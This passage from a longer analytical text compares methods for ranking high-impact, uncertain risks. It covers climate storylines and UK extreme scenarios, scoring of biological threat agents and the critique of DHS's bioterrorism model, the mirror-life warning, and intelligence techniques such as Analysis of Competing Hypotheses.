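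The first example, a flood in the Swiss Alps in October 2011, shows how the method works. The analyst first chooses the drivers, which here were fresh snow, a warm front and an "atmospheric river" (a long, narrow band of very moist air). Next, the analyst checks that these can physically occur together and in the right order. In 2011 they did, as a cold front brought heavy snow from 8 October and the warm front and moist air arrived on 10 October. The analyst then follows the causal chain. Rain and melted snow ran off together, flooded the valleys and set off mudflows that blocked roads and a tunnel.

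The analyst adapts the storyline to a warmer future by changing a driver and tracing the consequences again. Warmer air would bring more moisture to the mountains. Such events would probably become rarer in autumn and more common in winter, when frozen ground sheds more water but colder snow needs more heat to melt. The analyst can therefore use evidence about trends without assigning a probability to the storyline itself.

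Shepherd and colleagues give four reasons for working this way. One is that people respond more readily to an event they can picture. Studies had warned since 1995 that a storm surge could flood New York's subway, but the city opened a new station at South Ferry in 2009, for about $550 million, without substantial flood controls. Hurricane Sandy flooded it three years later. The studies, some of which simulated particular imagined storms, did help persuade the transit authority to take the cheaper precaution of removing signal equipment from the tunnels before Sandy arrived. Shepherd and colleagues argue that this let most of the subway start running again within a week instead of a month.

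Storylines also let planners work backwards from a decision. Water managers in the upper Colorado River basin identified which aspects of their system's behaviour mattered to them, then tested the system against three regional climate simulations. Their "hotter and drier" storyline included wildfires, beetle infestations and dust on the snow, all of which affect the water supply.

The third reason is that storylines can separate what scientists know well from what they don't. Theory, observations and models consistently show that the air will become warmer and moister, but models give different results for winds and storm tracks. Researchers can therefore fix the amount of warming and write a storyline for each wind pattern. For winter storms in central Europe and winter drying around the Mediterranean, the difference between the most extreme storylines was as large as the change that several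 degrees of global warming would produce.

Finally, storylines can cover outcomes that the models leave out. The Dutch Delta Commission split sea level rise into its components and described how each might plausibly develop under extreme warming. Anyone could then challenge a single component. When other researchers reached higher figures with a similar method, the Dutch government's flood programme commissioned a new study of the consequences.

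### The IPCC's changing label

Climate scientists often call these cases "high-impact, low-likelihood" outcomes and sort them into four classes:

- weather extremes that are unprecedented or that combine several hazards
- warming or other global change beyond the IPCC's likely range
- tipping points, thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes in a self-reinforcing way
- the climatic effects of unexpected human actions, such as a surge in emissions or one group's attempt to cool the planet.

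They have also proposed a toolkit for each outcome, with a storyline of how the climate could get there, a storyline of the impacts and the thresholds at which people could no longer cope, a set of early-warning signs, and a monitoring system to look for them. Monitoring would let a government watch for signs of the outcome instead of paying for full protection at once. Waiting can make sense when defences are expensive and may never be needed, but only if the signs would come early enough to build them. The toolkit also has to serve people with different vulnerabilities. A collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet would threaten a coastal town in western Europe but might hardly affect an inland farmer, whose crops would suffer instead from the cold and drought of an AMOC collapse.

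In 2021, the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report used storylines for very high warming and for sea level. Under very high emissions, it gave a likely sea level rise of about 0.6–1.0 metres by 2100, but added that scientists could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres because of deep uncertainty about ice sheets. This was close to what Sutton had asked for. But the report's glossary defined "low-likelihood, high-impact" outcomes as those whose probability is low or not well known. Like the UK's old category of "risks under review", the label covered both unlikely events and those whose likelihood nobody could assess.

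The Seventh Assessment will contain the IPCC's first chapter devoted to abrupt changes, tipping points and other high-impact events. The IPCC says governments agreed the outline in February 2025, and it scheduled expert review of the first draft for August to October 2026 (IPCC, 2026). The chapter's planned title still contains the phrase "low-likelihood high impact events". Participants at a Paris workshop in November 2025 recommended replacing it with "high impact potential events". *Earth system high-impact events, tipping points and their consequences* (WCRP and IPCC, 2026) explains that they thought "low likelihood" wrongly implied that the IPCC had assessed the probability and found it low. They also considered storylines helpful under deep uncertainty. These are the participants' views, not IPCC policy.

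The *Glossary of terms, and guidance* (2026) from the Met Office, the UK's national weather service, replaces the old label with "high-impact climate possibilities". It deliberately excludes two of the four earlier classes, compound weather extremes and unexpected human actions.

### Six long-term scenarios for the UK

*High-Impact Low-Likelihood Climate Scenarios for Risk Assessment in the UK*, by Arnell, Hawkins and colleagues, adapts the method for planners. Its scenarios describe changes at the edge of, or beyond, the 2018 national climate projections that UK planners normally use. Each of the six long-term scenarios has a narrative, a diagram of causal links and indicative figures. Arnell and colleagues deliberately assigned no likelihoods to the scenarios and describe them only as physically plausible.

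| Scenario | Driver | Indicative change in the UK | Source of the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced warming | Very high emissions, high climate sensitivity or greenhouse gases escaping from natural stores | Changes expected with global warming well above 4°C by 2100 | Most extreme results in the 2018 projections |
| Cleaner air | Rapid cuts in aerosols, particles that cool the planet | Up to 0.75°C of extra warming, peaking in 2040 | Three climate models |
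| Volcanic eruption | A tropical eruption on the scale of Tambora in 1815 | Up to 2.5°C cooler and 20% drier, fading within five years | Simulation of a very large eruption |
| Stronger Arctic warming | A weaker winter jet stream, farther south | Winters 1.5°C cooler by 2100 than otherwise | Model years with weak, southerly jets |
| Ocean circulation change | Collapse of the AMOC, or of a smaller circulation called the sub-polar gyre | Up to 6°C or 2.5°C cooler | Model experiments |
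| Enhanced sea level rise | Rapid ice loss from Greenland and Antarctica | 2.0–2.2 metres by 2100 | High-end IPCC projections |

The evidence behind these rows varies in strength. For example, scientists disagree considerably about how Arctic warming affects the jet stream, but they know from past eruptions that a large one cools the climate. *High-impact low-likelihood climate scenarios for the UK* (Arnell, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), a separate background report, assesses how much confidence to place in each storyline's implications for the UK, which is different from the probability that the event will happen.

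The second set describes extreme months and seasons, which could come in any year. For these, the team worked in the opposite direction, first identifying plausible extremes from weather records and models, then adding a "backstory" of the conditions that could cause them. A hot month is 4–6°C above the long-term average, and a cold one 4–7°C below it. A wet month has 2.5 to 3 times the average rainfall, a dry one only a tenth of it, and a windy month has average wind speeds 60–80% above normal. Four more scenarios last many months, including one in which storms from the west bring three times the usual rain.

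Planners can add these extremes to any long-term projection. This assumes that departures from the average stay about the same size even as the average changes. The team checked this assumption against the 2018 projections and found it reasonable, except for summer rainfall. Wet summers become less common in those projections but still occur, so they depart further from the average as it falls.

### From an ocean current to a river

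As the AMOC carries water north, the water loses heat to the air and becomes dense enough to sink and return south at depth. In the AMOC scenario, fresh water from melting ice or extra rain makes the surface less salty and therefore less dense. If enough of it arrives, the sinking weakens, the current brings less salt from the south, and the sinking weakens further.

Arnell and colleagues estimated the effect on the UK using "hosing" experiments, in which modellers add fresh water to a simulated North Atlantic. The experiments show how cold the UK could get after a collapse, but not whether melting ice would supply enough water to cause one. The team assumed for illustration that the collapse would begin in 2030 and reach its full effect in 2050. By then the UK would be up to 6°C cooler than without the collapse, with 25–35% less summer rain. Another group's model had produced very similar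 changes in temperature and rainfall for London, which gives the figures some support.

A planner adds these changes to a standard projection. If a town is projected to be 3°C warmer in 2050 than in the recent past, subtracting the full 6°C makes it 3°C cooler instead. If summer rainfall is projected to fall by 23%, the storyline might subtract another 25 percentage points, for a total fall of 48%.

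In *Hydrological impacts from transient high-impact low-likelihood climate scenarios for Great Britain*, Kay (2026) applied the scenarios to 12 standard climate simulations and fed the results into a river model with a one-kilometre grid. An AMOC collapse was possibly the most concerning case, because increased snow could substantially change seasonal and high flows in northern Britain. Stronger Arctic warming partly offset the expected increase in high flows in the north, while a collapse of the sub-polar gyre made that increase larger.

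The enhanced warming scenario takes the most extreme result at each place, and these results can come from different simulations. Kay warns that the resulting regional averages may be improbable because the extremes might not occur together. The scenario may therefore not meet the requirement that a storyline be self-consistent.

Arnell and colleagues based the sea level figure on the 95th percentile of the IPCC's high-end projections, rather than on a model ocean forced to collapse. This gives a rise of 2.0–2.2 metres around the UK by 2100, compared with 1981–2000. It does not imply a 5% chance of a larger rise, because the projections already assume the high-end account of ice loss. But the figure still depends on a choice about probability, and another UK team that chose a different percentile got slightly lower figures.

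### Vivid stories and attention

Storylines work partly by being vivid, but vividness may also distort judgement. Shepherd and colleagues appeal to availability bias, the tendency to underrate dangers that have not happened recently and overrate those that have. If a story can make up for missing experience, it can also make an outcome seem likelier than it is. Added detail can have the same effect. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported that people rated a deadly flood caused by a Californian earthquake as more likely than a deadly flood anywhere in North America, although the second includes the first. However convincing it sounds, a storyline of five steps, each with an even chance of following from the one before, has a probability of about 3%.

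When a storyline gives no likelihood, readers still supply their own. Macneill, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *An Up-HILL Battle*, held focus groups with 29 Met Office staff and found that people's emotional reactions depended less on the terms used than on the context, including unstated assumptions about timing, likelihood and certainty. All the participants worked for a weather service, so ministers or the public might react differently. Macneill and colleagues also note that earlier research found no evidence that talk of tipping points makes people see climate change as riskier or act on it. The Met Office now advises against the word "collapse", which it considers misleadingly emotive. People use the word for at least four different changes in the AMOC.

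Defenders of worst-case scenarios usually answer the simpler charge of scaremongering. Sutton calls that charge misguided because policymakers need to know about high-impact outcomes. The climate scientist Ed Hawkins, in the National Centre for Atmospheric Science's *Climate scientists explain*, says the aim is preparation, not fear. Both are good reasons to publish worst cases, but neither addresses the worry that a dramatic case will draw attention away from a dull one.

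Shepherd and colleagues argue more convincingly that attention is already skewed towards past disasters. The UK built the Thames Barrier, and the Netherlands its Delta Works, after the North Sea flood of 1953. A storyline can offset some of that bias, and using several reduces the influence of any one. The UK scenarios help because they give a modest warming from cleaner air the same treatment as the loss of an ocean current. So far, how dramatic a scenario is has not determined whether planners use it. Ocean circulation collapse is the most widely cited of the UK's six extreme climate scenarios, but sea level rise is the only one that planners have widely adopted.

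### Choosing between storylines

Storylines do shorten the list of hypotheses. Arnell and colleagues rejected abrupt changes in the South Asian monsoon and in El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, because the direct effects on the UK would be small or within the range of scenarios they already had. This is a gate, a yes-or-no condition like the demand for positive support, but it is narrow because the scenarios leave out indirect effects. A failed monsoon, for example, could raise food prices in Britain without changing British weather.

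Past climates help us decide which catastrophes to list, but seldom how to rank them. Stocker, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Reflecting on the science of climate tipping points to inform and assist*, note that the AMOC weakened frequently during the last ice age. According to McCarthy, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Climate change impacts on ocean circulation relevant to the UK and Ireland*, it has been mostly stable for the past 12,000 years, apart from one disputed weakening. The ice-age record shows that large changes are possible, but the climate then was too different from today's for us to estimate how often they would happen now. Experts have given probability ranges for such tipping points, but these rest on judgement.

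The likelihood of a major eruption, however, can be estimated. Eruptions on Tambora's scale have happened about once or twice every thousand years, which implies a roughly 7–14% chance of one before 2100. A planner who treats all six scenarios as equally unquantifiable ignores that information. The Met Office more usefully advises stating the likelihood and the confidence in it where evidence exists, and acknowledging where there is none.

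The scenarios do not measure harm either, because they describe changes in weather and sea level but not how those changes would affect people. Kay's river flows can fill part of this gap, as can the indicators for heat, cold, farming, wildfire and runoff in *High-impact low-likelihood climate risks in the UK* (Arnell, 2026). With these, a water company could rank the storylines by the damage to its own network and test its plans against the worst. A port would get a different ranking, and there is no common scale for combining the two. A government can use the storylines to design higher sea walls and farms able to survive a 6°C cooling, but if it can afford only one, the storylines cannot help it choose.

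## Scoring biological threats against fixed criteria

A public health agency cannot stock a vaccine against every disease, so it needs a way to rank threats. One method is to score every threat on the same properties, such as how often the disease kills and whether it spreads from person to person. Outbreaks and laboratory studies provide evidence about these properties but almost none about whether somebody will attack, or with which germ, and biological attacks have been too rare to provide it. Scoring therefore usually leaves out the probability of an attack and ranks threats by what would happen if one occurred.

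### Four criteria and three categories

Rotz, Khan and colleagues (2002), in *Public Health Assessment of Potential Biological Terrorism Agents*, describe how the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, decided what to prepare for. On 3 and 4 June 1999, specialists in infectious disease and public health met with health officials, law enforcement officers, and civilian and military intelligence experts. They went through five existing lists of possible biological weapons, and those with security clearance also read intelligence reports. They judged each agent (a germ or toxin) on four criteria:

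- Health impact: how much illness and death it would cause.
- Delivery potential: whether an attacker could expose a large population to it, and whether it would then spread between people.
- Public perception: how much fear and civil disruption it would cause.
- Preparedness needs: what special stockpiles, surveillance or diagnostic tests a response would require.

The participants used their judgement to choose the most worrying agents. CDC staff then looked for objective indicators for each criterion, scored each agent from zero to three plus signs on each one, and sorted the agents into categories. Category A, the highest priority, contained smallpox, anthrax, plague, botulism, tularaemia and viral haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola. Category B agents, such as brucellosis and cholera, would generally cause less illness and death and needed only specific improvements, such as better laboratory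 tests. Category C held agents that might become threats as scientists learned more about them. The CDC planned to keep assessing these agents and to rely on general improvements in detecting unexplained illness.

Smallpox easily outranks brucellosis. It kills about 30% of untreated patients, compared with 2% or less for brucellosis, it spreads between people, and in 1999 the country needed more vaccine. Other cases were much closer. If the plus signs are added up, which is not how the CDC says it decided, every Category A agent scores at least 10 and every Category B agent at most 9. Tularaemia scores 10 and glanders, a disease mainly of horses, scores 9. They tie on delivery and glanders is rated deadlier, but tularaemia gets one more plus for preparedness needs and one more for public perception, so without the perception column both would score 9.

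The preparedness criterion also means that an agent can fall in the ranking without becoming less dangerous. Rotz and colleagues expected smallpox to drop once the country had enough vaccine. That is sensible for deciding what to buy next, but it means the categories are not a ranking of danger.

The group had no information on whether attackers would prefer one agent to another, so it left likelihood out. It also left out genetically engineered agents, because nobody could predict their properties or say what preparations they would need. In autumn 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to American politicians and news organisations, and five people died. Anthrax was in Category A, but its inclusion is weak evidence for the method, since the list included most of the obvious candidates.

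### Scores, weights and a sum

The US government also keeps a list of "select agents", germs and toxins that laboratories may hold only under strict rules. The law requires a review every two years, and experts used to rank the agents largely by judgement. Pillai, Fruetel and colleagues (2022), in *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation*, tried a more explicit method. They compiled the published evidence on 73 pathogens and scored each one on 15 criteria, from 0 for the lowest concern to 10 for the highest. Specialists in each pathogen checked the evidence and the scores. The total for an agent is

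A = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a₁₅w₁₅

where each a is a score and each w is the weight of that criterion. Dividing by the total of an imaginary agent with 10 for everything puts the result between 0 and 1.

The weights given to each criterion can determine which agent ranks higher. This is true of two hypothetical agents if Agent X scores 9 for severity and 3 for spread, while Agent Y scores 5 for severity and 8 for spread.

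| Weight on severity | Weight on spread | Agent X | Agent Y | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 7.2 | 5.9 | X |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 5.4 | 6.8 | Y |

The order changes when the weight on severity passes 5/9, or about 0.56. No experiment can determine whether the weight should be 0.5 or 0.6, because it reflects how much severity matters compared with spread. If X had scored higher on both criteria, it would have ranked first under any weights.

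Pillai and colleagues asked 13 experts to rank the criteria by importance. Ten put the case fatality rate (the share of patients who die) first, but the group disagreed widely about other criteria, such as long-term effects. The researchers therefore sorted the criteria into three groups with weights of 3, 2 and 1. They tried this with groups of five, four and six criteria, and again with groups of three, three and nine.

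Next, Pillai and colleagues replaced the single total with two, one for how feasible an attack would be and one for its consequences. An agent had to pass a threshold on each. To test the weights, they generated thousands of random combinations, in which the most important group could count up to a hundred times as much as the least important. Most agents stayed on the same side of the thresholds, and the researchers concluded that the classification was robust.

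Smallpox and Ebola qualified every time, but two respiratory viruses with obvious relevance to pandemics did not. The SARS virus qualified in about 60% of combinations under the first grouping and 7% under the second. The H5N1 bird flu virus qualified in 0% under the first and 67% under the second. These differences came only from how the criteria were grouped, since the evidence about the viruses was the same.

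Weights also depend on who is asked. *Communicable Diseases Prioritized for Surveillance and Epidemiological Research* (Balabanova, Gilsdorf and colleagues, 2011) ranked 127 pathogens for Germany's public health institute, using ten criteria and weights from 86 experts. On a scale of 0 to 10, epidemiologists and public health specialists gave the number of new cases a median weight of 8, while clinicians gave it 5.5. For absence from work and school, the medians were 5 and 8 respectively. Only eight clinicians took part, so the exact size of these gaps means little, but doctors who treat patients could reasonably have different priorities from officials who count cases.

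Missing evidence is a further problem, because a scoring sheet has no way to record "unknown". Six of the 73 pathogens had fewer than ten known human cases. Doctors mostly publish the severe cases of a rare disease, so a fatality rate based on them will probably be too high. Pillai and colleagues therefore gave such pathogens a standard 4 for severity and 2 for fatality. This correction is reasonable on average, but it gives little-known pathogens a fairly low score, and someone who reads only the total can't tell them from pathogens known to be mild.

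### One low score can be enough

A weighted sum lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another. Pillai and colleagues invented four test agents that should never qualify, including one that causes no severe disease and kills nobody but scores 10 on nearly everything else. With equal weights, its scores add up to 114 out of 150, or 0.76. The real agents under the strictest controls mostly scored between 0.64 and 0.77. Using weights of 3, 2 and 1 in the first grouping lowers that test agent's score only to 0.66.

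Separate thresholds for feasibility and consequences can exclude an agent that scores too low on either. As an alternative, Pillai and colleagues tried a logic tree, which drops any agent that falls below the cut-off on even one criterion, whatever its other scores. The reasoning is that a competent attacker would discard a plan with one fatal flaw, however many advantages it had. The tree also includes the question of whether regulating an agent would itself do harm. This kept the virus that causes COVID-19 off the list during the pandemic, when many laboratories needed to work on it. The drawback is that a mistake in a single score can exclude a dangerous agent, because its other scores can't compensate.

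Pillai, West and colleagues (2023) then applied the same approach to livestock diseases in *Application of multi-criteria decision analysis techniques and decision support framework*. They scored 41 pathogens, 24 of which were already on the government's list. The table compares each method's results with the lists in force.

| Pathogens | Method | Listed agents it would drop | Unlisted agents it would add |
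|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Weighted sums | 8 | 0 |
| Human | Logic tree | The same 8 | 0 |
| Animal | Equal weights | 5 | 4 |
| Animal | Experts' weights | 6 | 0 |
| Animal | Logic tree | The same 6 | 0 |

Regulators had already proposed removing all six animal agents and seven of the eight human ones. The eighth, the bacterium that causes botulism, is under the strictest controls because its toxin is so deadly. Pillai and colleagues saw little justification for keeping the bacterium itself under those controls, since it is common in soil and rarely infects people.

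Experts had drawn up the existing lists by considering much the same properties, so this agreement shows that the method can imitate their judgement. It doesn't show that the judgement is right. In the human study, the researchers chose thresholds after plotting the scores, which had no natural gap between listed and unlisted agents. Pillai, Fruetel and colleagues (2023) scored 16 crop diseases in *Application of multi-criteria decision analysis techniques and decision support framework* and disclosed that experts who suggested changes to scores often knew how the changes would affect the results. The sum and the tree used the same evidence sheets, so an error in those sheets would affect both.

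The method is more useful for recording the reasons behind a decision. Attempts to remove an agent from the list often cause bitter arguments, and a score sheet at least lets the two sides see whether they disagree about the agent's fatality rate or about how much weight fatality should get. Scoring also exposes criteria that nobody can measure. Pillai and colleagues dropped public perception, the criterion that had separated tularaemia from glanders, because fear is hard to predict and changes over time.

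### An attacker who adapts

The US Department of Homeland Security tried to estimate the missing probabilities. Its Bioterrorism Risk Assessment of 2006 ranked 28 agents by expected deaths. The National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* explains the method, which engineers had developed for nuclear reactors. An event tree split an attack into 17 stages, from the terrorists' first decisions to the detection of the attack. Experts supplied a probability for each branch, more than 5,000 for each agent. The model then multiplied the probabilities along each path by the deaths at the end of it.

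DHS had asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the assessment. In 2008 the council's committee recommended that nobody use it for decisions until DHS had corrected it. The main objection was that the model treated a terrorist's choices as chance events, like the failure of a valve, even though terrorists can see what a government has prepared for and attack in some other way. The committee concluded that the analysis should calculate the probability of each choice instead of taking it as an input.

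Suppose terrorists could use either of two agents, each of which would kill 1,000 people, and experts estimate an 80% chance that the terrorists would choose Agent 1. The government can afford only one of three measures.

| Measure | Deaths from Agent 1 | Deaths from Agent 2 | Expected deaths if the 80% stays fixed | Deaths if the attacker adapts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine against Agent 1 | 0 | 1,000 | 200 | 1,000 |
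| Vaccine against Agent 2 | 1,000 | 0 | 800 | 1,000 |
| More hospital capacity | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 |

If the probability of each attack is fixed, the vaccine against Agent 1 looks best by far. But if the attackers learn of the vaccine, they will use Agent 2, and the vaccine will save nobody. Extra hospital capacity is the best defence against these attackers because it helps whichever agent they choose. In symbols, the government picks the defence d that minimises the largest value of D(d, a), where D is the number of deaths and a is the attack.

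The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* proposes three models of this general kind. The first turns the terrorist's branches in the event tree into decisions that maximise damage. In the second, the government invests in defences, the attacker observes them and strikes, and the government then uses them to limit the damage. The third uses game theory and allows for uncertainty about the consequences. The committee also recommended exercises in which people play the terrorists, but noted that these reveal weaknesses without showing which defence to buy.

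Five members of the committee, Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008), made a shorter argument in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*. They wrote that experts using the method before the attacks of 11 September 2001 would have given small probabilities to the choice of the World Trade Center as a target and of aircraft as weapons, and that multiplying these together would have made the risk look insignificant. This objection is weaker, because it applies to any calculation of expected harm for a rare event, and underestimating every probability by the same factor would not change the ranking. The more serious problem is that fixed probabilities stay the same when the defences change.

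The committee also criticized DHS for rescaling its results so that the risks of all the agents added up to 1, which hid whether the top agent was expected to kill ten people or ten thousand. It added that DHS's epidemic models needed more data than anyone had for any pathogen on the list.

DHS (2008) answered a draft of the report in detail. It said that the committee had examined the wrong disease model, one proposed for the next edition, and that the officials who used the rankings had wanted relative risks. It acknowledged one mathematical error, which it said had not affected the results. On the main objection, it replied that intelligence analysts had considered the terrorists' aims when they estimated the probabilities. It also argued that the committee's models assumed an enemy that was too capable. Even the US government, with years of sophisticated modelling, could not always predict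 the consequences of an attack, so terrorists could hardly be sure of choosing the worst one. A realistic model would require information that nobody had about what the terrorists believed the consequences would be.

The last point is a good one, so the right-hand column of the table is an upper limit. If the attackers noticed the vaccine only half the time, expected deaths would be 600, the same as with more hospital capacity. But the objection still holds despite the analysts' knowledge of terrorist aims, because a probability estimated under today's defences may be wrong once the government changes those defences. To compare the three measures properly, DHS would have had to ask the analysts for new probabilities under each.

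DHS also said that it had run a simpler multi-criteria scoring alongside the event tree, and that this scoring confirmed 75–80% of the ranking. Most of the ranking therefore did not depend on the tree, which is reassuring but makes it harder to justify estimating thousands of probabilities for it.

In its October 2008 *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report*, DHS promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later editions. DHS said the 2008 edition already included several, but Parnell and colleagues thought none of that edition's changes affected their criticism. The GAO, Congress's auditor, later reported that since 2010 DHS had used new laboratory research to update its data on eight agents. Better data would improve the estimates of harm, but the modelled attacker would still not respond to defences.

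### Disease X and pathogen families

A method that scores known agents leaves out any that nobody has discovered. The German group had considered a criterion called "emerging potential" but removed it as ambiguous, since any pathogen can emerge or re-emerge. Its final ranking put the SARS virus in the second of four priority groups and other coronaviruses in the third. The ranking was meant to guide routine surveillance and research in Germany, so it was not a failed forecast of COVID-19. But its criteria mostly measured the burden of disease at the time, which is zero for a virus that has not yet infected anyone.

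In 2018 the World Health Organization (WHO) added "Disease X" to its short list of priority diseases for research, alongside named threats such as Ebola and Lassa fever. Disease X stood for a serious international epidemic caused by a pathogen not yet known to cause human disease. The entry has no properties to score, but it gives funders a reason to pay for work that would help against many diseases, such as adaptable vaccine technology and plans for rapid clinical trials. The "disease X" in the UK's risk register serves a similar purpose.

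COVID-19 arrived less than two years later. The virus was new, but it belonged to the same family as the viruses that cause SARS and MERS, which were already on the WHO list. Researchers working on MERS had learned how to stabilise the viral protein that a vaccine needs to imitate, and several COVID-19 vaccines used the same technique.

In July 2024 the WHO built this idea into its method. More than 200 scientists reviewed 1,652 pathogens, covering 28 families of viruses and a core group of bacteria. They judged how likely each family was to cause an international emergency. They also named prototype pathogens, representative members that researchers can study to learn how to make vaccines and treatments for the rest of the family. This research would give scientists a starting point if a new member of the family infected people.

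Ranking families makes the list of unknowns more manageable, but experts still have to judge the families, and members of the same family can differ in ways that matter. The method also assumes that the next threat will resemble something that already exists.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right glove. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror organism would have all of these reversed. Nobody has made one, and none is known in nature.

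In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal Science that nobody should try to build mirror bacteria, and published a technical report of about 300 pages with their reasons. Some of them had wanted to build such cells, including the biologist Kate Adamala, who had been working towards one and stopped after studying the risks. The group thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and gave no probability of catastrophe. They based their warning on how such a bacterium could cause harm.

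The immune system recognises microbes largely by the shape of their molecules and uses enzymes to break them up. Both processes would probably work badly on a mirror bacterium. The viruses and microscopic predators that limit ordinary bacteria would have the same difficulty. A mirror bacterium that could find enough food might therefore infect people, animals and plants with little in nature to stop it.

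The evidence for these steps is uneven. Experiments with mirror proteins support the claim that enzymes digest them poorly and that the immune system responds to them weakly. Whether a mirror bacterium could grow well inside a body is less certain, because many nutrients there would have the wrong form for it. The claim that it would spread through whole ecosystems is an inference from the earlier steps, and nobody can test it directly without creating the danger. Still, the hypothesis is much more than a bare possibility, because its mechanism has partial experimental support. It also meets all three of Hansson's criteria for seriousness: a mirror bacterium would be new, could spread without limit and would disturb complex systems.

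None of the scoring methods would have picked out a mirror bacterium. The CDC's experts left engineered organisms aside in 1999. Under the rule Pillai and colleagues used, a mirror bacterium would get the standard 2 out of 10 for fatality because it has no known cases. It also belongs to none of the WHO's pathogen families.

Critics have mostly questioned how urgent the danger is and how far restrictions should reach. Ting Zhu, a biochemist in China whose laboratory makes mirror-image enzymes, argued in Nature in 2025 that fear of a distant organism should not hold back research on mirror molecules. These molecules might make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and unlike an organism, they cannot reproduce. The scientists behind the warning also wanted most of this research to continue. It is harder to decide which steps towards a mirror cell should be off limits. One candidate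 is a mirror version of the ribosome, the structure that makes proteins in every cell. It would be useful for making drugs but would also remove a major obstacle to building the organism.

Scientists discussed what limits to set on mirror life research at conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025, but governments moved more slowly. In January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which sets the Doomsday Clock, named mirror life among its reasons for moving the clock closer to midnight and complained that the world still had no plan for dealing with it.

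The case for deciding against mirror bacteria without estimating a probability rests heavily on how little society would lose or spend by not building them. Most of the expected benefits come from mirror molecules, which chemists can make without a living mirror cell. Few laboratories could attempt to build one, and funders can decline to pay for it. Not building them would take almost no money away from work on other threats, whereas a smallpox vaccine stockpile takes a great deal. Society could therefore make this decision without settling whether mirror life is a greater danger than smallpox.

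## Intelligence analysis: weighing hypotheses by evidence and watching for signs

Most dangers are harder to avoid than mirror bacteria, so governments also need to know how far new evidence should move a hypothesis up or down the list. Intelligence agencies constantly face this problem, with evidence that is incomplete and that an opponent may have planted.

The best-known procedure in intelligence analysis is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). Richards Heuer, a veteran of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), described it in the CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). He thought most analysts pick the answer that seems most likely and then look for evidence to support it, without noticing that much of this evidence fits other answers equally well.

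### Eight steps and an anthrax outbreak

In April 1979, people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk began to fall ill with anthrax, and at least 66 died. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. US intelligence suspected a leak from a military laboratory in the city.

The method in Heuer's chapter, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, starts with a group of people from different backgrounds listing every reasonable hypothesis. They should drop a hypothesis only if evidence counts against it, not just because nothing supports it yet. More than seven hypotheses may be too many to handle. For Sverdlovsk, three might be enough: tainted meat, a laboratory leak and sabotage.

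In the second step, the analysts list the evidence, including their own assumptions and anything they would expect to see but haven't. The third step is to put the hypotheses across the top of a matrix and the evidence down the side, then work along each row, marking whether the item fits each hypothesis. With the evidence now available, the matrix might look like this:

| Evidence | Tainted meat | Laboratory leak | Sabotage |
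|---|---|---|---|
| The patients had anthrax | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| The Soviet government blamed meat | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Autopsies showed that victims had breathed in the spores | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Most victims lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory | Inconsistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |

The fourth step is to remove evidence that doesn't help distinguish between the hypotheses, which here means the first two rows. Heuer compares such evidence to a fever, which shows a doctor that a patient is ill but not with which illness. The other two rows contain diagnostic evidence, which is more likely under one hypothesis than under another.

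Next, the analysts work down the columns and favour the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. The leak has no marks against it, sabotage has one and meat has two. Heuer calls this ranking rough because some items of evidence matter more than others, and he wants the analysts to make the final judgement themselves.

The sixth step is to ask what would change if a key piece of evidence were wrong. The KGB confiscated hospital records in Sverdlovsk, so an analyst might distrust the medical evidence. Without the autopsies, the meat and sabotage hypotheses would tie, but the leak would still rank first. The analyst then reports how likely each hypothesis is, not just the top one.

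Finally, analysts name future observations that would change their minds. In 1980 an analyst could have named a list of the victims' addresses as one such observation. Researchers obtained the addresses after the Soviet Union collapsed, and their 1994 map of the strip made the meat explanation very unlikely. Some Western scientists had found that explanation plausible until then.

### How far one item should move the odds

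The marks in the matrix don't show how strongly an item counts for or against a hypothesis. A likelihood ratio does. If E is the evidence and H1 and H2 are two rival hypotheses, then

odds of H1 against H2 after seeing E = odds before × P(E|H1) / P(E|H2)

Suppose satellite pictures show large fermentation tanks at a new plant, which could be making biological weapons or vaccines. If the chance of seeing the tanks is 0.8 in both cases, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. Analysts then learn that the plant has no equipment for filling vials. If the chance of this is 0.6 for a weapons plant and 0.1 for a vaccine plant, the odds of weapons rise sixfold.

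| Probability of weapons beforehand | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | About 6 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 | About 6% |
| 1 in 2 | About 86% |

The evidence raises the probability in every row, but it doesn't determine which row to start from, and nobody can credibly state a starting probability for a catastrophe without precedent. Likelihood ratios still help people who disagree about that probability, because an analyst who starts at 1 in 10,000 and another who starts at 1 in 100 can both accept that the new evidence multiplies the odds by six.

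The ratio also shows that an absence of evidence may mean little. Before India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, US agencies had reported no sign that it would do so soon. Heuer argued that they should have asked whether they could expect to see any sign of a test that India was trying to hide. If the chance of seeing no sign was 0.9 when India was hiding a planned test and 1 when it planned none, seeing no sign should have lowered the odds of a test by only a tenth.

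### Trials with analysts

After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken reports of Iraqi weapons of mass destruction, a 2004 law made US agencies use structured techniques such as ACH, though hardly anyone had tested whether they worked.

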